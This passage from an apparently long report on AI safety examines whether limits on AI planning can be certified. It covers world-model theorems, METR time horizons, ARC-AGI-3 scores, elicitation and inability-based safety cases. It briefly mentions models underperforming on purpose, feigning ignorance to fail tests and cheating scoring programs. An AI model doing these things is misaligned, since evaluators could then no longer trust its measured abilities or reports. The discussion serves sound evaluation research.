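Some problems also appear to need more computation than a quick policy can do, so we shouldn't expect a network that answers in a fixed number of layers to solve every Sokoban level. This limit would hold whatever the network had learned, but it guarantees only that the network will fail on some levels, not which ones. The level that worries a safety tester may be one of the 681.

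## What success on unseen goals shows about a system's knowledge

The agents with forward-backward representations could pursue goals that nobody had trained them for because they had learned where each action tends to lead. If every system that succeeds on unseen goals needs such knowledge, developers have another way to limit competence. They could keep a system ignorant of some domain, which would guarantee that it cannot plan well there. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that supports the claim that such systems need this knowledge, but the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds.

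### A theorem about deep goals

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some probability P that never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, can see which state it is in, and does not choose at random. The Tower of Hanoi fits this description, but Sokoban does not, because a box pushed into a corner is stuck there.

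As in the notation for competence certificates, a goal is an ordered list of conditions, each of which must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth n is the length of its longest list, and the failure rate δ again measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy.

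Suppose an agent has failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Then an observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses can estimate P for every state, action and outcome, and each estimate satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Together, these estimates form a world model because they are enough to predict the likely results of any series of actions. The theorem holds regardless of how developers trained the agent or what is inside it.

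If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 10 is at most √(0.5/8.1), or about 0.25. The estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, a range too wide to show much knowledge. At depth 101 the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so on every goal up to depth 1,001, its error is also at most about 0.07.

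The agent may still know very little about rare events. For an accident with a probability of 0.01, the formula at depth 101 allows an error of about 0.015. The agent could therefore perform as required on all these goals while treating the accident as impossible.

### Learning P from the agent's choices

Suppose a warehouse robot's worn gripper picks up a box with probability P, and an observer wants to infer P from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can move left and then grip at the shelf ten times with at most k successes, or move right and then grip ten times with more than k successes. The first move commits the robot to one of these alternatives without changing the odds of a successful grip, so the observer can stop watching after that move.

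If P is 0.5, the chance that more than four grips succeed is 62 per cent, so a robot that chooses perfectly moves right when k is 4. The chance that at most five succeed is also 62 per cent, so it moves left when k is 5. The observer tries every k from 0 to 10, finds that the robot switches at 5, and estimates P as 5/10.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 90 per cent of the better bet's. When k is 4, the worse bet wins 38 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent as often as the better one, so this robot also switches at 5. An observer who knows only the failure rate and the switching point can calculate that P lies between about 0.44 and 0.56.

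Each grip uses two sub-goals, one for gripping at the shelf and one for the result, so ten grips and the first move make a goal of depth 21. At that depth the general formula allows an error of 0.17. The formula is looser than the calculation for this robot because its proof uses a cruder inequality that holds for every P and δ.

The observer needs only these bets, so the agent has to keep to its failure rate on just one short list of goals for each combination of state, action and outcome.

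Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can learn P from an agent that optimizes only the next step. Suppose the robot has several ways to grip a box and wants only to be holding it a moment later. Its choice shows which grip is best, but not whether that grip works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. If all the grips work equally well, every choice is optimal whatever P is, so no choice can rule out any value of P.

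### Agents that failed some goals completely

The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random moves. At every depth tested, they had no chance of achieving some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the formula gave no guarantee.

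The procedure still worked as long as the average failure rate was fairly low. For agents that had made 10,000 random moves, the average error in the estimates was 0.066 at a goal depth of 10 and 0.031 at a depth of 200. For agents that had made only 500 moves, the average errors were 0.171 and 0.155, so deeper goals hardly helped.

The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the procedure. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 moves give about 100 tries at each. An estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average.

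The procedure in this experiment recovered each agent's world model using only the agent's choices. But Richens and colleagues had built the agents to learn a world model and plan with it, so the experiment cannot show that a network would acquire one when nobody had built it in. That claim rests on the theorem and on studies of particular networks, such as the Sokoban ones.

The procedure is also hard to scale. It examined 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome in this small world. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks has about 3.5 billion states. The researchers leave more scalable methods to future work.

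### Agents that randomize or cannot see everything

Many agents choose partly at random, and few can see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases, provided δ is below one half.

This condition is needed because a robot can do fairly well by tossing a coin to choose between the two bets. It picks the better one half the time, so it achieves at least half the best possible chance on every goal, and its choices reveal nothing about P. When δ is below one half, the robot has to favour the better bet whenever the two differ enough, and the observer can look for the point where its preference changes. The error bound is larger than for a robot that does not randomize. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.36 instead of 0.17 for ten grips, and 0.12 instead of 0.07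 for fifty.

The result for hidden states holds even for an agent that sees the same thing wherever it is, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no deadline. If the robot wanders at random, it will eventually grip at the shelf, whether or not it notices. After the first move, wandering is as good as any other policy, so the robot only needs to know which bet is more likely to win.

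As Cifuentes points out, this result depends on how one states the goals. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

The extraction procedure also works with simpler goals when the agent does not randomize. A bet about ten grips combines 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible sequence of successes and failures, but Cifuentes uses goals with only two. For example, the robot could bet on one success or on several failures in a row. If P is 0.3, a robot that chooses perfectly prefers three failures in a row (34 per cent) to one success (30 per cent), but it prefers one success to four failures in a row (24 per cent). From these two choices, the observer can conclude that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Because the goals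 are fewer and simpler, the theorem covers more agents, including some that are not very general.

### Knowledge without search

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. It does not show that the agent uses that information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An enormous table could list the best action for every goal and every history of events. An observer could work out the gripper's odds by giving the table the same bets. But looking up an action involves no comparison of plans, because whoever filled in the table had already compared them.

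A network can therefore have an accurate world model without containing any search, so evidence of a world model is not evidence of search. Developers of a broadly capable agent also could not certify that it has no world model, because any agent with a low failure rate on all deep goals has one in the sense of the theorem.

This also weakens a certificate that a network contains no search. The extraction procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it works even if the developer keeps the weights private. In principle, someone could extract the world model from a network with no search and give it to a program that searches. The certificate would still be true of the network, but the network's knowledge would now be guiding a search.

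### Ignorance as a limit on competence

The theorem also implies that a lack of knowledge limits an agent's ability. If the world model that an observer extracts from the agent is wrong by more than the formula allows, the agent cannot have failure rate δ on all goals of depth n.

Suppose the robot's gripper works with probability P, which is either 0.2 or 0.8, and nothing in the robot's training indicates which. The robot has to make the same first move in both cases. With k = 5, if it bets on at most five successes and P is 0.8, it wins 3 per cent of the time, while the other bet would have won 97 per cent. If it bets on more than five and P is 0.2, it wins less than 1 per cent of the time, while the other bet would have won 99 per cent. Whichever way it bets, its failure rate is above 0.96 for one of the two values of P.

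This kind of limit is attractive because it does not depend on how the robot makes its choices. It applies both to a robot that searches and to one that follows a bundle of heuristics, and a faster computer would not help either of them, because both lack a fact they need. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent's ability to generalize depends on its ability to learn how the world works. In a domain that nobody can model, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks.

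The system must also have no way to find out what it doesn't know. A robot that could test its gripper twenty times before betting could usually tell a success rate of 0.2 from one of 0.8. The certificate's conditions would therefore have to cover practice runs, internet access, memory that lasts between tasks, and any person who might tell the system the answer. Richens and colleagues expect agents in poorly understood domains to need to learn as they go, at a pace limited by their environment.

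Developers also cannot limit a system's knowledge just by training it only on harmless goals, because a world model does not specify a goal. A robot that has learned exactly how boxes fall so that it can avoid dropping them also knows enough to drop one on somebody. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to handle any task in the same world. Developers would instead have to withhold knowledge of the domain, which would also prevent the system's harmless uses there.

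An agent can succeed at new goals without knowing every causal relationship in its world. Suppose a warning light and a motor fault always appear at the same moment. To pursue any goal in that world, an agent needs to know only that they appear together. If somebody disconnects the light, the agent also needs to know which causes the other. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result to show that coping with changes to the world requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent could therefore stay within a limit on how well it handles unfamiliar situations and still exceed a limit on how well it achieves unseen goals.

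It is also difficult to show that a system is ignorant. The extraction procedure may understate what an agent knows, because an agent with an accurate model can still plan badly and make poor bets. Better evidence would come from outside the system. For example, if a building's lock codes were changed after the system's training ended, and the system has no way to learn anything new, it cannot know the new codes.

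### Success at one harmful goal

Even when the agent certainly lacks the knowledge, the theorem implies only that it does badly on at least one deep goal, and it may still do well on the harmful one.

Suppose a burglar robot has time to try one of two doors. One opens with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, but the robot believes that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. It still chooses the better door and gets in 90 per cent of the time. Its mistaken beliefs make it do badly on other goals. If it has to bet on whether two attempts at the better door will both succeed, it bets that they won't, and it wins 19 per cent of the time instead of 81. The robot is far from having a failure rate of 0.1 on all goals of depth five, but it breaks in as often as a robot with perfect knowledge would.

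The robot got in because it only had to know which door was better. The proof about agents that optimize the next step uses the same fact, since such an agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

An agent with unlimited time may not even need to know which option is better. In the worlds that the theorem covers, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach every state. It therefore has a failure rate of zero on any goal of the form "eventually, reach s", such as "eventually, every disk is on peg C", and on any list of such goals, although it knows nothing. With twenty disks, a random player would take an extremely long time, but the goal has no deadline. A certificate that relies on the agent's ignorance therefore needs a time limit.

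A system's ignorance limits it most when its plan depends on a choice with many wrong answers and it cannot retry. Suppose a vault has a million possible codes and locks permanently after one wrong attempt. A system with no information about the code has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, however well it plans. If the vault allows a hundred attempts, the chance rises to one in ten thousand. With only two possible codes and one attempt, the system succeeds half the time by guessing.

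In a competence certificate, ε is the chance of a lucky guess. This holds only if every plan for the harmful goal has to go through the vault door. To be sure of that, somebody would have to know every way into the building, including any that people might miss but the system might find.

### Certifying one transition at a time

The theorem assumes that an agent keeps the same failure rate on every goal up to depth n, and few real agents do. To prove that an imperfect agent must exceed any given failure rate on some deep enough goal, Lu and colleagues make the agent repeat a goal. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving a goal is 95 per cent of the best possible. If it has to achieve that goal 45 times, returning to the start after each, and it behaves the same way every time, its chance falls to 0.95^45, or about 10 per cent, of the best possible. So although the formula implies that sufficiently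 deep goals yield an arbitrarily accurate model, fewer and fewer agents meet the theorem's assumption as the depth increases.

They propose to certify an agent on one transition at a time, where a transition is a combination of state, action and outcome, such as gripping at the shelf and ending up with a box. The bets are slightly different from before. The robot chooses between exactly r successes in n attempts and exactly r + 1. The point at which it switches shows which number of successes is most likely, and this places P in one of n + 1 equal intervals between 0 and 1. If the robot sometimes takes the worse bet, the boundaries of the intervals become blurred. For δ below one half, the error is at most

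1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 10, this is about 0.09. Because n counts attempts here, not sub-goals, the corresponding figure from Richens and colleagues is 0.17 (depth 21), not 0.25 (depth 10). The table compares the guarantees for these values of P and δ.

| Attempts | Goal depth | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes, agents that randomize | Lu and colleagues, certified transitions |
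|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In this example, the formula for certified transitions is tighter when there are few attempts, but the original formula is tighter beyond roughly 240. The last term of the certified formula does not shrink as n grows, so its error limit never falls below about 0.03.

Lu and colleagues tested their method on agents in another random world with 20 states and 5 actions. As in the earlier experiment, the agents planned with a model they had built from random moves. With 100 attempts per transition, 29 per cent of the tested transitions passed when δ was 0.1, and 7 per cent passed when δ was 0.01.

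In a maze of 625 squares, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent usually fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops. This is one case study, with objects placed to create the contrast, but it shows how a certificate might help someone decide which tasks to give an agent.

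The method takes the true value of P as an input, so the person running the test must already know P or have a good estimate from a simulator or records. From the agent's choices, the method calculates the range in which P would have to lie if the agent's failure rate were δ, and it certifies the transition if the true P falls inside that range. The certified estimates are therefore accurate partly because the method discards those that disagree with the true value.

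The test also covers only the agent's first move, so a robot that always bet correctly and then did nothing would pass. The test can show that the warehouse robot made the right bet about ten grips, but not that the robot would then go to the shelf and grip ten times.

At best, the method can show that an agent is reliable, which sets a lower limit on its ability, but a failed test does not set an upper limit. Lu and colleagues make no claims about transitions that fail, because they cannot tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with an accurate one. If the agent plans badly, better planning would let it succeed with the knowledge it already has. An agent that knew the odds perfectly but wanted to seem ignorant would also fail the test.

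## Whether tests can show that a system cannot plan further

A system may fail a test through bad luck, and statistics can account for this. When every attempt fails, as in the earlier example of 128 failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the system's chance of success, with 95 per cent confidence. For 300 independent failures the limit is about 1 per cent, because a system with a 1 per cent chance of success would fail all 300 attempts only about 5 per cent of the time.

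That figure applies only to what the testers sampled. If they ran one task 300 times, it limits the system's chance of solving that task. If they drew 300 tasks at random from a large collection and ran each once, it limits only the system's average chance over the collection, as with the random Tower of Hanoi targets. Running 50 tasks six times each also makes 300 attempts, but the repeats add no information if the system either always solves a task or never does. Failing all 50 would then leave open the possibility that it can solve up to 6 per cent of the collection.

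The figure also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a system to show its full ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The 300 failures all came from one prompt, one set of tools and one budget, so more runs with the same setup cannot show whether a different setup would work. A system might also do badly on purpose, and testers could not tell this from the failure count.

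### The time a skilled person needs

The best-known measure of how long a plan an AI system can carry out comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests such systems. The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this length measures difficulty, not how long the AI system runs, which is usually several times shorter.

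Measuring a task's length by the time people take to finish it also doesn't count moves. A person shifting one disk a second would need 291 hours to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, but a programmer could write a few lines of code that print the solution. The task's length therefore depends on whether the people being timed may use a computer.

Each system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

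log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here t is the task's length, p is the chance of success, and METR adjusts α and β until the curve matches the system's results. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defined a system's 50 per cent horizon as the length at which the curve gives even odds. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve gives odds of four to one.

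AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's inventors, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in late 2025. On its older set of tasks, METR put the model's 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve relating task length to the odds of success. The longer task is 10.7 times as long as the shorter one, and the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each further 10.7-fold increase in length divides the odds by four again.

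*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) provides a curve to compare with this one. It considers a system with the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Each additional 4 hours 49 minutes of task length would halve that system's chance of success.

| Chance of success | Task length on METR's curve | Task length with a constant failure rate |
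|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours | 11 hours |
| 10% | 206 hours | 16 hours |
| 1% | about 12,000 hours | 32 hours |

The 12,000-hour estimate, about six years of full-time work, is not credible. METR has no tasks anywhere near that long, so the number comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. The other curve gives a length almost 400 times shorter. The other curve does not match Opus 4.5 at the 80 per cent mark, but that mismatch is on short tasks and is weak evidence about very long ones. METR declines to publish even a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. A 1 per cent horizon would need many more very long tasks, which are harder to make and to time.

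The figure is also sensitive to small errors in the two points that determine it. METR (2026) estimated in March that noise in the task lengths may make leading models' 50 per cent horizons about 30 per cent too long and their 80 per cent horizons too short. The 80 per cent horizons should perhaps be raised by about 20 per cent. Both corrections are very uncertain, but if both applied to Opus 4.5, the 1 per cent point would fall from about 12,000 hours to about 1,500.

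The straight-line assumption is doubtful as well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems, allowing difficulty to follow any curve that never falls as human time increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI systems, although they take people very different amounts of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes falls in the flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

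Still, the table shows that a 50 per cent horizon is not an upper limit. Even with a constant failure rate, the system succeeds one time in ten on tasks more than three times as long as its horizon. On METR's curve, it succeeds one time in five on tasks longer than a working week.

An average success rate can also hide differences between tasks. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again will not help much with the tasks it always fails, but users can rely on it for the tasks it always completes, even though its average success rate is about half.

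### Longer tasks than the suite contains

METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. If those 31 were a random sample of such long tasks, a system that failed them all might still be able to solve 9 per cent of long tasks in general.

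The more basic problem is that the best systems now complete some of the longest tasks. Tests can support an upper limit only if they include tasks that the system fails, and a suite whose longest tasks the system can mostly complete gives no information about longer ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. She points out that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29 per cent of tasks in the whole suite have no valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate.

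ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the time people take to complete tasks through the whole calculation. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the length of the horizons changed more. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The trend is therefore better established than the length of the horizons, which is what an upper limit depends on.

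Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models process images poorly. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Measured performance on real office work is lower too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of its own research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that the 80 per cent horizon on real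 work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He argues that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times too long, respectively.

If Naam is right, the benchmark overstates what these systems can do for a company. That is useful to an employer but doesn't help much in setting a safety limit. Company work is full of unclear instructions and unwritten background knowledge, whereas breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks, since an attacker knows at once whether he has got in. Tests on company work could far understate what a system can do on harmful tasks with clear goals and quick feedback.

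In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

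Failures like these are needed to establish an upper limit. But the models produced no useful designs in one particular setup, and METR's staff had to judge what counted as useful. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that a grader who cannot tell an adequate answer from an excellent one gives both the same mark, so a pass shows only that the system is somewhere above the grader's level. Tasks that a computer can score avoid this problem, but reinforcement learning also works best on them, so systems improve fastest on them.

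### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is relevant to the other two limits, novelty and unseen goals. A system plays a simple game on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. It has to try actions to learn how the game works, infer what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organizers use for their own tests, and 55 private games for a competition. People solve all of the games.

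The best AI system scored 0.50 per cent at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts all leading systems below 1 per cent. The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as which levels it completes, so a low score doesn't show that the system hardly ever succeeds at an unfamiliar game. Under the formula in *Schema* (2026), a system earns, for each level it completes, the square of the ratio between the number of actions a person took and the number it took, up to 1.15. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1, and the total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed.

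A system that solved every level but took twice as many actions as a person would score only 25 per cent. If it solved only the first three levels of a six-level game at that rate, it would score 7 per cent. Scores below 1 per cent do mean that the March systems did very badly, but a tester who needs to show that P(success) ≤ ε would have to count solved levels and ignore efficiency.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the organizers' standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, while the other also preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6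 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 at maximum, while with the other it was above 98 at both.

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in games that were unfamiliar to it. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation. A certificate that relied on Astra not knowing these games would have been useless after the first few moves, because Astra built a world model while it played.

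OpenAI had already seen a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose poor results on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled the company. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the model's reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. In one game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

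Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers cannot use the harness behind the 99.9 per cent. That is a fair complaint about a comparison between companies, where every model should have the same equipment, but it doesn't count against a claim about what Astra can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) draws this distinction between average performance, which takes a large sample to measure, and the best a system can achieve, which testers can explore with a few well-supported attempts. During such attempts, people can step in to fix a broken connection or another obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

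The organizers say that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. A low score is also inconclusive, because a system that failed every game could still be good at reaching unfamiliar goals in a setting closer to its training, such as writing software.

### How long a limit lasts

A limit on one system stops holding when somebody finds a better way to run it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing two settings was enough. Astra's 62.7 per cent was not a ceiling either, since the same post gives a higher figure. A limit on all available systems lasts only until a better system appears, which took about half a year on ARC-AGI-3.

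Horizons can be used to estimate roughly when a system could complete a dangerous task. METR's original paper found that the length of task that leading systems could complete doubled about every seven months, while Newsroom America reports that the chart METR updated in November showed it doubling every four months. If a dangerous task takes a skilled person 40 hours and the best system has a 50 per cent horizon of five hours, the horizon would have to double three times to reach 40 hours, which would take 21 months at the slower rate and a year at the faster one.

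But the danger would begin much earlier, because an attacker may be content with a small chance of success. For Opus 4.5, METR's curve gives a 22 per cent chance of success at 40 hours, while the curve with a constant failure rate gives 0.3 per cent. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit is far out of date on the day it is issued under the first curve and safe for a while under the second. Nobody has the long tasks needed to tell which curve is right.

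Forecasts are of limited help in deciding when to retest. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be under 15. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. A retesting schedule based on her January forecast would have been months too slow.

For a certificate covering a single system, the conditions matter more than the date. It would have to fix the weights, the harness, the tools, the computation allowed for each attempt, the number of attempts and the amount of human help. A company that runs the model on its own computers can enforce most of these conditions and can withdraw access when testers find a better harness. If it publishes the weights, anybody can change any of the conditions. Further training is then the hardest to control, since it can alter the system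 that the testers measured.

### Arguments from inability

Developers use such limits in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines how AI developers have adapted the practice. The simplest kind for an AI system is an inability argument, that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that names several dangerous abilities and offers evidence that the system lacks each, but it does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for systems of the near future.

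*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), develops the argument using cyberattacks as the example. Evaluators describe how a model could help cause harm, derive from each way a proxy task that testers can run safely, decide the settings in which the model will attempt it, and connect the results back to the main claim. If the model cannot do the proxy task, it supposedly cannot do the real task either.

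That inference holds only if the proxy task is no harder than the harmful one. We can often tell which of two tasks is harder for people, but that is a weak guide to which is harder for a system that relies on a bundle of heuristics. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions simple spatial tasks that AI systems fail and tasks that they do quickly but that would take people extremely long. A network might fail an easy exercise because none of its heuristics fits, then succeed at a harder attack that resembles its training.

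Proxy tasks with many steps give more information than a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network attack with 32 steps, so testers can count how many a system completes. Suppose a system performs each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and any mistake ends the run. It would complete all 32 steps in only 3.4 per cent of runs, and about half the time it would fail in all of 20 runs. The average run would complete nearly nine steps, so a report of no successes in 20 runs would understate what the system can do. If a person let the system try each step up to three times, it would finish 97 per cent of the time. In an inability argument, the testers therefore have to decide whether the attacker could provide that help.

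Tests must also match the attacker's tools, time, prompting and further training. METR's routine is an example of a serious but ordinary effort. Its staff try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run about a thousand attempts on a separate set of tasks, check whether the model had enough computation, and look for cases where it cheated the scoring program. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. Attackers who care about one target may have months, and they can learn from each other.

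Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the most serious objection to inability arguments. They accept that a success proves a lower bound on a system's ability but deny that evaluations can establish an upper bound. Controlled tests rely on their tasks being a good stand-in for real ones, and people outside the laboratory may get much better performance from the same system. Developers know that their precautions have to cover more than the abilities they have seen, but not how much more.

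Nobody seems to have refuted this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* treats it as common knowledge, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result is the kind of surprise that Barnett and Thiergart had in mind. A defender of safety cases can still answer that a safety case need only be compelling, and that engineers in other industries also argue from a limited number of tests. But engineers who test a bridge can use a theory of steel to predict how it will behave under loads they didn't try, while testers of a large network have no comparable theory for predicting its behavior in one harness from its behavior in another.

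Another answer is to put more effort into elicitation than any likely attacker could. If specialists with access to the weights, a large budget and permission to train the model further cannot make it complete a proxy task, a lone criminal using the public version probably can't either. This is a better argument, and it gives the safety case a claim about a stated group of attackers. It is weaker against governments, and it weakens over time even against the criminal, as computation becomes cheaper and better harnesses spread. Astra's scores also suggest that testers need a wide margin, because its results under two reasonable harnesses differed by 37 percentage points.

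*What Lies Beyond Perception* identifies one kind of inability that elicitation cannot remove. If two situations look identical to a system, it must respond to both in the same way, whatever prompt or budget it has. Suppose a lock has a red wire and a green wire, and cutting the wrong one jams it permanently. If the wires are equally bright, a robot whose only information comes from a camera that shows brightness cannot do better than chance. Somebody can establish this limit by checking the camera without running the robot, so it belongs with guarantees that need no tests. Watching the robot cut the wrong wire in half of the trials would not establish the limit, because the robot might have seen the colours and ignored them.

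Without a fact of that kind, an inability argument has to be kept up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that a safety case in other industries covers the system's whole life, from the start of development to decommissioning. For a model on a company's own servers, that would mean repeating the tests whenever a better harness appears and shutting the model down if it passes a proxy task. If the weights were published, the company could repeat the tests but could not shut down the copies.

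## Limits on planning that are proved by construction

Testers have to repeat an inability argument whenever somebody finds a better way to run the system. Developers could avoid this by building a limit into the system and proving that it holds. The rule program for the Tower of Hanoi has such a limit, but it follows only two rules, which anybody can read. For more capable systems, researchers have tried to derive a limit on novelty from the way a system picks its plans, and a limit on horizon from the number of layers in a network.

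### Sampling from the best plans that trusted people would make

A system that always picks the plan with the highest score is dangerous if the score leaves something out. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market may not take into account whether it causes a crash. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, uses this example in *New paper* (2015) to introduce an alternative by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, which she called a quantilizer.

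A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source would produce each possible plan. It ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. For example, a firm that wants fast delivery routes could set q at 0.01, draw 10,000 routes from a model of its experienced dispatchers, and pick one of the fastest hundred at random.

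Let p(x) be the base probability of plan x. The quantilizer picks each plan it has kept with probability p(x)/q, since dividing by q makes the kept probabilities add up to one. It never picks any of the others. For any set of plans E, therefore,

P(the quantilizer picks a plan in E) ≤ p(E)/q.

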